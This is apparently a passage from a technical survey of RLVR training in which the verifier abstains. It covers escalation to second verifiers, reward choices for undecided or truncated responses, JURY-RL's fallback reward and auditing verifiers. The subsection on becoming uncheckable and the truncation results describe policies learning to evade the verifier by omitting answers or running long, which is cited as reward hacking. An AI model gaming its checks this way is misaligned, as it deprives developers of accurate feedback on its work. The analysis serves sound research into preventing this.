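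This result is weaker evidence against abstaining than it seems, because hard filtering relied entirely on approvals that were usually wrong instead of abstaining on doubtful prompts. Chow's rule would forbid this at a threshold of 0.8. The experiment also didn't test soft rewards, since it softened the votes but left the rewards at 1 or 0. The verifier can also be too weak to help. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model that could barely write code, the pseudo-labels became less stable than under plain voting.

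### Asking for a second opinion

A verifier in doubt can also escalate, which means getting more evidence before deciding. Suppose the penalty is 5 for an error and 1 for an abstention, and a second verifier is wrong 5% of the time. Its errors add an expected penalty of 0.25, so consulting it is better than abstaining if the penalty for the call is less than 0.75. If the two verifiers tend to make the same mistakes, the second is wrong more often on the escalated cases, so escalating helps less.

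Rejections by a rule-based checker are natural candidates for escalation. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected on mathematics problems and found that 38.5% were correct. They counted a response as correct only if two language models agreed, and a manual check of 200 such responses found one mistake. A verifier that rejects only when the probability of correctness is below 0.2 should not have rejected these responses based on the checker's result alone.

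TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that sees only the responses the checker rejects and can overturn the rejection. It raised average accuracy on four test sets by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and added 6% overhead to training. On a test set of answers that are hard to verify, the gains were 10.0 and 6.4 points. On AMC problems, Qwen2.5-7B did 1.2 points worse. The team trained on questions where the checker was known to reject correct answers, so the gain on an ordinary dataset may be smaller.

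TinyV can only turn the checker's rejections into acceptances, so it can add false positives but cannot remove them. Gupta and Joshi note that its false-positive rate is unreported. TinyV uses the same reference answer as the checker, so although it can recognize an unusual format, it cannot supply a missing reference or reliably notice a wrong one.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) combined a rule-based checker with a model-based verifier in a similar way. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points, while training took 25.7% longer. Training longer with the rules alone did not reach the same accuracy. On a broader dataset, where the rules accepted only 47% of correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points. Better verification doesn't always help this much. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, which was far more accurate than a rule-based checker in offline tests but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

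Accuracy also depends on which cases are escalated. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, sending doubtful cases to the second verifier gave an accuracy of 74.1%, while sending the same share of cases at random gave 70.1%. Consulting the second verifier every time required more calls and gave 73.5%.

When a task has no reference answer, the verifier can look for evidence itself. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A judge model lists what must be true if the task succeeded, then returns "success", "failure" or "uncertain". If it returns "uncertain", a second model inspects the computer and reports back, up to twice. If a task requires notes on every slide of a presentation, finding one slide without notes is enough to prove failure. GPT-5.4, used as the judge, requested a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict.

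The team trained the judge on tasks with known outcomes. The judge received the highest reward for a correct verdict without an inspection, and a larger penalty for a wrong verdict if it hadn't requested an inspection. It received the lowest reward for remaining uncertain after the inspections. In Chow's terms, the penalty for abstaining is then larger than the penalty for an error, so the judge always does better by committing to a verdict once it has used up its inspections.

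Across three benchmarks, the trained 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the true outcome 74.1% of the time, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.4 with worked examples. Its inspections also used 48% to 60% fewer tokens. Training an agent on its verdicts raised the share of tasks solved in at least one of four attempts by 3.2 points, and by 5.4 points on tasks spanning several applications, which the agent had not trained on. But when the judge remains uncertain, the agent receives a reward of 0, the same as for a failure.

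## What reward should a response get when the verifier abstains?

VeriCUA counts an unresolved case as a failure. A developer could instead give the response a different reward or leave it out of the update. The effect depends on whether the verifier abstained on the whole group or only part of it.

### When the verifier abstains on the whole prompt

If all eight responses get the same reward, each has an advantage of zero, whether that reward is 0, 0.5 or 1. Dropping the prompt has almost the same effect. *DAPO* (2025) drops every group whose rewards are all equal, as Gupta and Joshi note.

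Keeping a prompt with zero advantages differs from dropping it in two ways. If training uses a KL penalty, the penalty still pulls the policy toward the starting model on a kept prompt, but not on a dropped one. Dropping prompts also makes the gradient larger, because the software averages the update over fewer prompts. If the verifier abstains on 28 of 128 prompts, averaging over the remaining 100 makes the gradient 28% larger than averaging over all 128.

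The choice of constant also affects the reported reward. *Verification*, the documentation of a project that trains agents to operate the data-flow tool NiFi, lists a default reward of 0.5 when missing data make the result inconclusive and 0 when the verification software fails. Suppose the verifier abstains on 20% of prompts and a policy passes 30% of the rest. The same policy then has an average reward of 0.34 if abstentions receive 0.5 and 0.24 if they receive 0.

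Giving every response the same reward when the verifier abstains is harmless only if their total rewards are also equal. Suppose a pipeline also pays a bonus of 0.1 for correct formatting, and four of the eight responses earn it. The standard deviation is then 0.05 and the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if the verifier had accepted four responses and rejected four. The policy would learn formatting this strongly from a prompt that provides no signal about correctness, so dropping the prompt is safer.

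The reward must also be the same for the whole group. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of random rewards, a separate fair coin toss sets the reward for each response. The eight tosses in a group all agree less than 1% of the time, so almost every group produces an update in a random direction. Even a constant reward of 1 can reinforce all eight responses, including incorrect ones, in algorithms that do not subtract the group's mean reward.

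### When the verifier abstains on some responses

Suppose the verifier accepts three of the eight responses in a group, rejects three and abstains on two. The software can give the two undecided responses a reward, or it can mask them by setting their advantages to zero so that they do not contribute to the update. When masking, it can either exclude them from the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, or count their rewards as zero in those statistics and mask them afterward.

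| Treatment of the two undecided responses | Accepted | Rejected | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Count as 0, then mask | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Leave out, then mask | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Pay the mean of the judged responses (0.5) | +1.15 | −1.15 | 0 |
| Pay 1 | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 |

Giving both undecided responses a reward of 0 produces the same advantages as a perfect verifier if both are wrong, as does giving them a reward of 1 if both are correct. Masking never matches those advantages exactly, but it never pushes an undecided response in the wrong direction.

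Giving undecided responses the mean reward of the judged ones makes their advantage zero, because adding values equal to the mean leaves the mean unchanged. It also lowers the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.43, so the judged responses get slightly larger advantages than under masking.

More generally, if m is the share of judged responses that the verifier accepts, an undecided response gets a positive advantage when its reward is above m and a negative one when it is below. A fixed reward of 0.5 is neutral in this group only because m is 0.5. It favors undecided responses on hard prompts, where m is low, and penalizes them on easy prompts, where m is high. If the verifier had accepted one of the six judged responses, each undecided response would have an advantage of +0.71. If it had accepted five, the advantage would be −0.71.

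### The incentive to become uncheckable

The policy can partly control whether the verifier can judge its response. It can omit the final answer, use notation that the parser does not handle, or write until it reaches the length limit. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) studies a general form of this problem, in which an agent's actions affect whether it observes a reward, and an unobserved reward is different from a reward of zero. In one example, the agent sees rewards only after it turns on a monitor, which carries a penalty. It does best by reaching the goal with the monitor off, because the reward counts even if the agent doesn't see it. In RLVR, a response that the verifier leaves undecided receives only the reward that the developer assigns to such responses, so that reward determines whether the policy benefits from producing them.

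Let q be the chance that a response would pass if the verifier could judge it, and let m be the mean reward. Being uncheckable is always at least as good for a response as being judged if abstention earns a reward of 1, and never better if it earns 0. If the software leaves uncheckable responses out or gives them the mean reward, being uncheckable is better whenever q is below m.

In the example group, a response with a 20% chance of being correct has an expected advantage of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 under the leave-out rule if the verifier can judge it. If the same response omits its final answer, its advantage is 0. Masking therefore removes the expected penalty for a response that is probably wrong when the verifier can't check it. Uncheckable responses can become more common without the policy planning it, because training makes wrong answers less likely and some of the probability they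 lose can go to masked responses.

A reward of 0 for abstentions removes this incentive to produce uncheckable responses, but it also penalizes correct responses in forms that the verifier cannot handle. A developer can choose a reward in between. In the example group, a reward of 0.25 gives each undecided response an advantage of −0.42, compared with −0.98 for a rejected one. Being uncheckable then raises a response's expected reward only if its chance of passing would otherwise be less than 25%.

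### Evidence from truncated responses

The closest tested case to abstention is truncation. Training software cuts off any response that reaches a maximum length, usually before the final answer, so the verifier cannot determine whether the response would have reached the right answer. By default, most software treats truncated responses as failures.

The policy adapts to that default. In *PAEC* (2026), the response limit was 3,072 tokens, and about a tenth of responses exceeded it at the start of training. Because truncated responses could not earn a reward, the policy gradually learned to finish within the limit.

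*DAPO* argues for masking truncated responses because a truncation penalty can punish sound reasoning merely for being long, which adds noise to the reward. Masking these responses made training more stable and improved accuracy on AIME problems. As an alternative, the paper proposes adding a length-dependent penalty to the correctness reward.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared three of the rules in the table above: paying 0, counting truncated responses as 0 and then masking them, and leaving them out. The policy was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with groups of 16 and a limit of 8K tokens (about 8,000). In the main training run at this limit, about 40% of responses were truncated at first. The report separates two ways to raise the reward:

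overall accuracy = share of responses that finish × accuracy among those that finish

If 60% of responses finish and half of those are correct, overall accuracy is 30%. When truncated responses earned 0, the policy first learned to finish more often. Accuracy among finished responses fell sharply during the first 100 steps, but overall accuracy rose.

When the software left truncated responses out, the opposite happened. Accuracy among finished responses rose, but the share that finished kept falling, and so did overall accuracy. The report calls this "a form of reward hacking." The algebra above predicts it, since a policy loses nothing by failing to finish a problem it would probably get wrong. Counting truncated responses as 0 before masking them gave results in between.

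When the team tested the models with a 32K-token limit, which seldom cuts off a response, all three rules gave the same accuracy on AIME 2024. Masking had therefore neither harmed nor improved the policy's mathematical ability. The policy trained without masking used fewer tokens, and the team decided against masking.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared masking overlong responses with penalizing them and found that the better choice depended on the length limit. At 8K tokens, where about 30% of responses were too long at first, masking clearly helped. The benefit was smaller at 16K and nearly gone at 24K. At 32K, the penalty worked better, by 1.2 points on each of two AIME sets and by 1.5 and 2.9 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Although the AIME differences are close to what chance could produce (the AIME 2024 score has a standard deviation of 0.7 points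 even when averaged over 64 attempts per problem), the penalty scored higher on all four tests.

*Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training techniques, also found that masking helped substantially at 8K. At 20K, the mask mostly removed unproductive responses, and the policy trained with it wrote longer responses.

A likely explanation is that the limit affects which responses get cut off. A short limit cuts off many responses that were progressing toward a correct answer, so a penalty is often undeserved, while a long limit mainly cuts off responses that are repeating themselves or making no progress, so a penalty is usually right. This does not explain why the Skywork team saw no benefit from masking at 8K. The two teams started from different models, and Skywork measured AIME accuracy at a much longer limit than it used in training.

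Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, masked only some truncated responses while training models to write code. They chose these at random from the truncated responses that the verifier had not found incorrect and whose last 128 tokens did not repeat the 128 before them. When they masked all truncated responses, performance rose quickly and then fell rapidly. Selective masking was more stable than masking all or none of them, and ended with higher performance.

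Randomly masking truncated responses works much like giving them an intermediate reward. If a truncated response would get an advantage of −0.77, masking 30% of such responses makes their average advantage −0.54. Training still discourages truncation, but less strongly. Even so, Li and colleagues found that masking 30% of truncated responses made response length grow about as fast as masking all of them.

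Truncation differs from other abstentions because the policy can nearly always avoid it by writing less. When a sandbox fails to start, the policy usually did not cause the failure, so leaving the session out, as ClawGym II does, creates little incentive to cause more failures. When a response omits a final answer that the prompt asked for, a reward of 0 teaches the policy to include one. The hard case is a complete response that the software cannot compare with the reference. A reward of 0 may punish a correct answer, and masking may encourage obscure notation, so it is worth running a second verifier before choosing a reward.

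### JURY-RL: a vote, a proof and a fallback

Paying a constant is safe when the verifier abstains on a whole prompt, but the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, tried to recover a useful signal from such prompts. Their method trains on mathematics problems without reference answers. The policy writes eight responses and votes, and a proof pipeline then tries to confirm the most common answer:

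1. One model translates the problem and the proposed answer into Lean, producing up to eight versions.
2. A second model checks whether a translation matches the original problem, and the software selects one that passes.
3. A third model makes up to 16 attempts to prove the translated statement.

If Lean accepts a proof, responses with the majority answer earn 1 and the others earn 0. If no attempt succeeds, the result is inconclusive and the responses get a fallback reward called ResZero.

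Let α be the share of responses that gave the majority answer. For each of the other responses, let z be the share of the remaining minority responses that gave the same answer, and let z̄ be the average of z over the minority. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty on the majority. Then

reward for a majority response = −cα + cα²

reward for a minority response = α(z − z̄) + cα²

ResZero assigns rewards that add up to zero within each group. It is meant to penalize the unproved majority and favor the more popular minority answers, with a stronger effect when the majority is larger.

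Suppose five responses answer 14, two answer 12 and one answers 9. Then α is 5/8, or 0.625. Each response that answers 12 has one match among the two other minority responses, so its z is 0.5. The 9 has no match, so its z is 0, and z̄ is 1/3. With c = 0.01, the value in the experiments, the rewards are:

| Answer | Responses | z | Reward | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (majority) | 5 | none | −0.002 | −0.03 |
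| 12 | 2 | 0.5 | +0.108 | +1.20 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | −0.204 | −2.26 |

The penalty on the majority nearly disappears. The main effect is to reinforce the answer 12 almost as strongly as a proved answer (+1.29 if three of eight responses gave it) and to discourage the answer 9. The pipeline tested neither answer, and the only evidence for 12 is that two responses agreed on it.

A small change in the votes can produce a very different update. If all three minority responses answer 12, their z values are equal, and the majority and minority rewards differ only in the terms with c. The rewards are then tiny, but GRPO divides them by an equally tiny standard deviation. Each 12 gets +1.29 and each 14 gets −0.77, as if the verifier had accepted 12 and rejected 14. If seven responses agree and one differs, the one that differs gets +2.65.

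This rescaling may explain why such a small c matters. Every positive c tested kept the policy's answers varied, but with c = 0 the number of distinct answers fell sharply during training. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, setting c = 0 in the first example would still give the 12s +1.15 and the 9 −2.31, so their description of c = 0 as equivalent to giving every response a reward of 0 does not follow from the formula.

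### How often is the unproved majority wrong?

The argument for ResZero depends on an inconclusive result being evidence against the majority answer. The pipeline tries only to prove that answer, so an inconclusive result can mean either that the answer is wrong or that it is correct but the pipeline failed to prove it. "Inconclusive" therefore covers both rejection and abstention.

On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers the pipeline confirmed were right (precision), and it confirmed 88.0% of the right answers (recall). A judge model had lower precision, 75.9%, but higher recall, 96.1%. The pipeline's false positives come mainly from translations that change the problem.

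While training Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues recorded how often the majority answer was right and how often the pipeline confirmed it. The last two rows below combine those records with the precision and recall to estimate what the fallback acts on, assuming that both stayed constant.

| | Start of training | Checkpoint 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer is right | 50.9% | 67.9% |
| Pipeline confirms the majority answer | 53.0% | 70.7% |
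| Result is inconclusive | 47.0% | 29.3% |
| Inconclusive results in which the majority is right | 13% | 28% |
| All prompts on which the pipeline confirms a wrong answer | 8% | 11% |

At the start of training, the unproved majority answer is wrong about 87% of the time, so discouraging it is usually reasonable. By checkpoint 400, it is right more than a quarter of the time, and in those cases ResZero pushes the policy away from a correct answer. The fallback applies to fewer prompts by then, but it is less reliable when it does apply.

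Rewarding a minority answer is harder to justify. When the majority was wrong, 78% to 85% of groups contained no correct response, so in most groups where ResZero rewards a minority answer, that answer is wrong too. Validation accuracy reached about 72% whether or not the pipeline also checked the second and third most common answers.

### How much does the fallback add?

Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 problems and compared ResZero with three other fallbacks. One gave every response a reward of 0, another rewarded the majority answer anyway, and the third rewarded a randomly chosen answer. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge.

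| Reward when the proof is inconclusive | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Majority answer | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Random answer | 30.14 | 27.80 | 37.03 |
| ResZero | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| No fallback needed (true references) | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Before training | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |

Random rewards did 2.8 to 6.2 points worse than zero reward on every model. ResZero had the best average of the four fallbacks on all three models and came close to training with true references. But zero reward already achieved 83%, 68% and 95% of ResZero's improvement over the untrained models, so most of the benefit came from the proofs.

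ResZero's lead over zero reward was 1.9, 1.2 and 0.7 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, the entire lead came from AMC problems, where ResZero scored 6.2 points higher. The averages on the other eight benchmarks were almost identical (43.48 for ResZero and 43.49 for zero reward), and zero reward did better on AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and instruction following.

The results for the majority fallback suggest that differences this small could be due to chance. If the majority answer earns 1 whether the proof succeeds or is inconclusive, the rule is identical to ordinary majority voting. Yet ordinary voting scored 32.64, 30.92 and 41.42 in the same study, up to 7.3 points more than the fallback. Chen and colleagues attribute the fallback's lower scores to its reinforcing a false consensus, but the formula gives both methods the same rewards. Unless the software differed in some other way, the gap reflects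 variation between training runs. Runs that collapse probably vary more than stable ones, so the comparison between ResZero and zero reward may be more reliable than this gap implies. Several runs of each would be needed to find out.

The proof pipeline also slows training. With Qwen2.5-7B, a training step took about 100 seconds without verification, and proofs added about 200 seconds when every answer was new. The added time falls during training because the software stores results and reuses them when the policy repeats an answer.

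The evidence for ResZero is stronger when a model gets several attempts at each problem. After training with ResZero, the three models solved an average of 59.4%, 48.5% and 64.0% of problems on five mathematics benchmarks with 4 to 16 attempts, compared with 48.0%, 44.3% and 61.4% after training with zero reward. ResZero also beat training with true references by 1.6 to 4.1 points. This fits the finding that ResZero keeps answers varied, since varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. For a developer who needs one good answer per question, zero reward is simpler and may do nearly as well.

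## What does training lose when the verifier abstains?

The policy learns nothing about the correctness of an undecided response, whether the pipeline masks it or gives it a neutral reward. Abstention can leave fewer training examples, change their mix, and prevent some kinds of correct response from ever being rewarded. More computation can replace the missing examples, but it does not by itself restore the mix or reward responses the verifier cannot judge.

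### Fewer examples and a different mix

Suppose 70% of the prompts in a dataset are easy, and the verifier gives a verdict on 95% of them. The other 30% are hard, and it gives a verdict on 40% of those. Overall coverage is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.785

Out of 1,000 prompts, the verifier judges 665 easy ones and 120 hard ones. To fill a batch of 128 judged prompts, the policy has to answer about 163, which adds 27% to the compute needed to generate responses.

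Abstention also changes the mix of prompts. Hard prompts now make up 120 of the 785 used in training, or about 15%, which is half their share of the dataset. Drawing more prompts from the same dataset does not restore their share, because the verifier abstains on the new ones at the same rates. A developer who looks only at the overall coverage of 78.5% would not notice that training had lost 60% of its hard prompts.

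The mix of prompts the policy learns from can shift even when abstention is unrelated to difficulty. Suppose the verifier judges a random 40% of the responses to each prompt, always correctly. In a group of eight responses, it must accept at least one for training to have something to reinforce.

| Share of the policy's responses that are correct | Groups with an accepted response at full coverage | At 40% coverage |
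|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99.9% | 88.9% |
| 12.5% | 65.6% | 33.7% |

Abstention removes about a ninth of these groups on the easier prompt and about half on the harder one, where a group often contains only one correct response.

### Correct responses that never earn a reward

A verifier may abstain on every answer of a certain form. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) compared several rule-based checkers, including one that parses plain numbers and returns "inapplicable" for percentages, intervals and sets. Suppose the reference answer is 0.35, one of eight responses gives 35%, and the other seven give wrong decimals. A checker that could parse percentages would give the correct response an advantage of +2.65. The numeric checker abstains on it and rejects the rest, so all the judged rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group.

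When a question asks for an interval, the policy has no other answer format that would earn a reward. The question is then left out of training as completely as if a curator had deleted it, although no one decided to exclude it. On other prompts, the policy will sometimes write 0.35 instead of 35% and earn a reward, so it can learn to prefer decimals.

The size of this loss depends on the dataset. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that DeepScaleR, a widely used training set, contains many numerical answers from competitions. A checker that handles only numbers could have high coverage on DeepScaleR but very low coverage on questions that ask for equations.

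### When reweighting can repair the loss

Statisticians classify missing data by what makes it missing.

| Category | What abstention depends on | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the prompt or response | A server fails on one session in ten | Fewer examples, with the same average mix |
| Missing at random | Features the developer can observe | A parser fails on more fractions than integers, but equally often on right and wrong ones | The mix changes, and reweighting can restore it |
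| Missing not at random | The unseen truth, even among cases that look alike | A judge is undecided more often about correct responses than wrong ones | The training data cannot reveal or repair the bias |

Despite its name, "missing at random" allows abstention to follow a strong pattern, as long as observed features fully account for it.

In the example above, reweighting works if the hard prompts that the verifier judges are representative of all the hard prompts. The developer weights each judged prompt by the inverse of its group's coverage, which is 1/0.95 = 1.05 for easy prompts and 1/0.4 = 2.5 for hard ones. The 665 easy prompts then count as 700 and the 120 hard ones as 300, which restores the original mix. In GRPO, the developer has to apply the weights to the advantages, because normalization cancels any rescaling of the rewards.

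Unequal weights make the average update noisier. A standard measure of the cost is the effective sample size, where w is the weight of each judged prompt:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / 1,487, or about 673, so the 785 weighted prompts give an average about as precise as 673 equally weighted ones. If coverage of the hard prompts fell to 4%, only 12 would remain, each with a weight of 25. The effective sample size would drop to 121, and one wrong verdict on a hard prompt would count about as much as 24 wrong verdicts on easy ones.

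A developer with spare prompts can avoid the extra noise by sampling hard prompts more often. To get 300 judged hard prompts and 700 judged easy ones, the developer needs responses to 750 hard and 737 easy prompts. This takes more computation and still assumes that the judged prompts are representative.

Neither method works where coverage is zero, and average coverage can hide this. Suppose half of the hard prompts have numerical answers, with 80% coverage, and the other half ask for intervals, with 0% coverage. Average coverage on hard prompts is then 40%. Weighting by difficulty brings hard prompts back to 30% of training, but all of them have numerical answers. Weighting by answer form as well doesn't help, because there are no judged interval examples to weight, and the formula gives an undefined weight of 1/0.

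When abstention depends on whether a response is correct, even complete records are not enough to determine the policy's accuracy. Suppose a verifier is given 1,000 responses of the same form and difficulty, and it correctly accepts 300, correctly rejects 200 and leaves 500 undecided. The policy's accuracy is 60% if the undecided responses resemble the judged ones, 30% if they are all wrong and 80% if they are all correct. The recorded verdicts are the same in all three cases, so no weighting formula can determine which accuracy is right.

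*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows a similar limit for wrong verdicts. The observations available during training are generally not enough to identify which accepted responses are incorrect, and the paper's correction requires audits that supply more information about correctness. This result concerns false positives, but undecided responses also need outside labels when nothing observable explains the abstentions.

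### Failures by subject

The harm from abstention depends on whether verifier failures are scattered or concentrated. Most of the evidence comes from verifiers that had to accept or reject, so it shows where they make mistakes. A verifier that could also abstain might do so in many of the same places, but few studies have measured this directly.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* measured the recall (also called completeness) of three rule-based checkers on responses from one strong reasoning model. The labels came from GPT-4o and agreed closely with human judgments (Cohen's kappa of 0.93).

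| Checker | Recall on mathematics (average of four datasets) | Recall on general science |
|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.93 | 0.47 |

These figures count rejections, some of which are probably hidden abstentions, since the paper notes that adding a model-based verifier reduced the share of responses that the software could not parse. If the VERL checker abstained on every correct response it now rejects, mathematics would make up 71% of the rewarded responses in a training set with equal numbers of correct mathematics and science responses.

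Mathematics isn't always the subject that verifiers cover best. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested model-based verifiers on about 4,000 expert-level questions, split almost equally across four subjects. One specialized verifier correctly judged 96.5% of responses in chemistry, 91.8% in physics and 89.2% in biology. Its overall accuracy of 89.1% implies about 79% for mathematics. These figures count both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected responses as errors. The study also recorded some abstentions by scoring verifiers 0 when their output contained no valid judgment. This happened in a test that limited output to eight tokens, which leaves a model little room to reason before judging.

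### Failures by difficulty

Verifiers without a reference answer have particular trouble recognizing correct answers to hard problems. For *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's responses to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it, and used known answers only to score the verdicts.

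Gupta and Joshi report that GPT-4o in this study rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so they could reject a correct response because their own solution was wrong. Zhou and colleagues found such mistakes in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems.

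Using a more capable verifier helped little on hard mathematics problems. Balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct responses accepted and the share of wrong responses rejected) leveled off at about 0.65.

These results also measure rejections and don't show abstentions separately, because the team counted a verifier's failure to give a valid verdict as half an acceptance and half a rejection. If GPT-4o had abstained on the correct responses it rejected, its coverage of correct responses would have been 51% in the hardest quarter and 99.4% in the easiest. The worked example's figures, 40% and 95%, are fairly close to these.

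In the same study, as mentioned earlier, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Stronger models make fewer obvious slips, and their wrong solutions tend to be internally consistent. Since J cannot exceed the share of wrong answers rejected, it was at most 0.17 for the stronger model.

If a policy's mistakes similarly become harder to spot during training, a verifier would have to abstain increasingly often to keep its error rate low. This risk is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it because they compared separate models rather than one policy at different stages.

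### Failures within a group

The correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors in the same group comes from 24,998 groups of eight responses that Xin sampled from Qwen2.5-1.5B. By the usual formula for clustered samples, each group of eight provides about as much information about the verifier's errors as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent responses.

The correlation was near zero for answers with units written as text, but 0.47 for fractions, 0.66 for intervals and 0.69 for square roots. The most common failures are not necessarily the most clustered. In a separate audit, Xin traced 93.0% of one checker's failures on supported answer forms to whitespace and punctuation. The 0.53 correlation is for errors, not abstentions.

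Suppose a verifier abstains on 40% of responses and its abstentions are just as correlated. The table compares this case with independent abstentions, using a beta-binomial model in which the abstention rate varies from prompt to prompt.

| | Independent | Correlation of 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with no verdict at all | 0.07% | 14% |
| Groups with all eight verdicts | 1.7% | 31% |

When abstentions cluster on the same prompts, many response-level abstentions become prompt-level ones. Many more groups also stay complete, so fewer prompts are affected. If the affected prompts share a subject or an answer form, the policy may get very little training on it.

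### Experiments that vary coverage

To isolate the effect of coverage, an experiment has to remove verdicts without changing the accuracy of the rest. Hu and colleagues' random-selection control nearly does this. It kept about 41% of the verdicts in each of three settings.

| Setting | Selected error rate, all verdicts | Selected error rate, random 41% | Accuracy, all verdicts | Accuracy, random 41% |
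|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.1% | 9.6% | 70.5% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.5% | 10.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% |
| A second set of word problems | 10.4% | 10.9% | 59.4% | 58.9% |

Discarding nearly 60% of the verdicts lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.7 points. The kept verdicts were also slightly less accurate, which may explain part of the drop. But the models were small, and the main experiments reused a stored set of responses.

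In the same paper, results from a series of stricter thresholds suggest that accuracy falls once coverage is low enough. When coverage fell from 29% to 13%, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 71.6%, while the selected error rate stayed at about 8%. This is weak evidence, because the thresholds kept the most trusted verdicts and may also have changed the mix of problems. The error rates are also inconsistent between the paper's tables. At 41% coverage, the selected error rate works out to 8.9% in this series but is 7.0% in the main comparison.

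The random cuts are the mildest kind of loss, in which verdicts are missing completely at random. None of these comparisons removed verdicts mainly from hard prompts while holding the error rate fixed, so they don't show how much the changed prompt mix in the worked example would harm training.

### The case for a smaller, cleaner set

Abstaining may still be worthwhile if wrong verdicts do more damage than missing ones. If a verifier cannot judge a random 20% of responses and tosses a coin for each of them, J falls to 0.8, so the average update shrinks by a fifth while its noise stays about the same. Because the reliability of an average depends on the square of the signal, 1,000 verdicts from this verifier are worth roughly 0.8² × 1,000 = 640 correct ones. Abstaining on the responses it cannot judge would leave 800 correct verdicts.

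The trade-off can be much steeper with real checkers. Xin compared checkers on 5,556 responses that people had labeled. An exact-match checker judged all of them and was right 75.9% of the time (about 4,217 right and 1,339 wrong). The numeric checker judged 30.9% of them and was right on 98.2% of those (about 1,686 right and 31 wrong). These results measure abstention directly, but Xin chose the sample to include many disagreements between checkers, so coverage in ordinary training would differ. The numeric checker's accuracy also depends partly on which answers it judges, and Xin did not train a policy with either checker.

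Training results suggest that better verdicts can matter as much as a large increase in data. *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports that Qwen2.5-7B, trained with only a rule-based checker, averaged 55.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, 1.8 points above a version trained on an easier dataset a tenth of the size. Adding a second verifier gained 2.3 points. But the second verifier helped by judging more answers correctly, which a verifier cannot do by abstaining.

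Hu and colleagues provide more direct support, since their best rule used 41% of the verdicts and gave higher accuracy than using them all. The calculation above would not predict this. If errors are random and equally common in both directions, the verdicts their rule kept are worth about 31% of a full set of correct verdicts, and all the verdicts together are worth about 67%. Training in that experiment was evidently not short of verdicts, which is also consistent with the small loss from discarding them at random.

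Yang and colleagues report the largest reductions in training data. On public benchmarks, one configuration of their DE-Venus software beat training on the full labeled set while using 57.9% of the data and 29.3% of the annotations. In a medical application, removing 28% of the examples kept results within 1.9 points of training on all of them. For safety training, 13% to 30.7% of the relevant data was enough to preserve the main safety scores, and training converged in 63% to 75% fewer steps.

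These results show that a well-chosen subset can replace a much larger dataset. DE-Venus chooses examples for their value to the policy. For example, it can exclude problems that are too easy or too hard and favor those on which the model is uncertain. An abstaining verifier instead keeps whatever it can check. If coverage falls as difficulty rises, it will discard many of the hard but solvable problems that a deliberate selection would keep.

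## How can a verifier be audited before training?

A developer can estimate a verifier's coverage and error rates before training by testing it on responses with known labels. People can label the responses, but this is slow, and a random sample may contain few examples of rare answer forms. A faster method is to construct each test case in a way that determines the correct verdict.

### Rewriting reference answers

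In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin builds test cases from the reference answers in existing datasets:

1. Take a reference answer, such as 1/2, and treat it as correct.
2. Rewrite it without changing its meaning, for example as 2/4. If the verifier rejects the new version, the rejection is a proven false negative.
3. Separately, change the meaning, for example by adding 1 to a whole number. If the verifier accepts the result, the acceptance is a proven false positive.
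4. If the verifier crashes, times out or cannot parse the answer, record that it gave no verdict.

Xin calls a reference and its rewritten version certified-equivalent. No person or stronger model has to decide whether the two answers match.

A checker may reasonably reject "The answer is 1/2" if it expects another program to extract the final answer first. Xin therefore recorded which kinds of rewrite each checker is meant to handle, and counted failures only on those. These decisions take judgment, so Xin published the record for others to dispute.

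A checker's coverage is the number of verdicts it returns divided by the number of inputs. When a checker had zero coverage of some kind of rewrite, Xin listed its error rate there as not applicable instead of zero.

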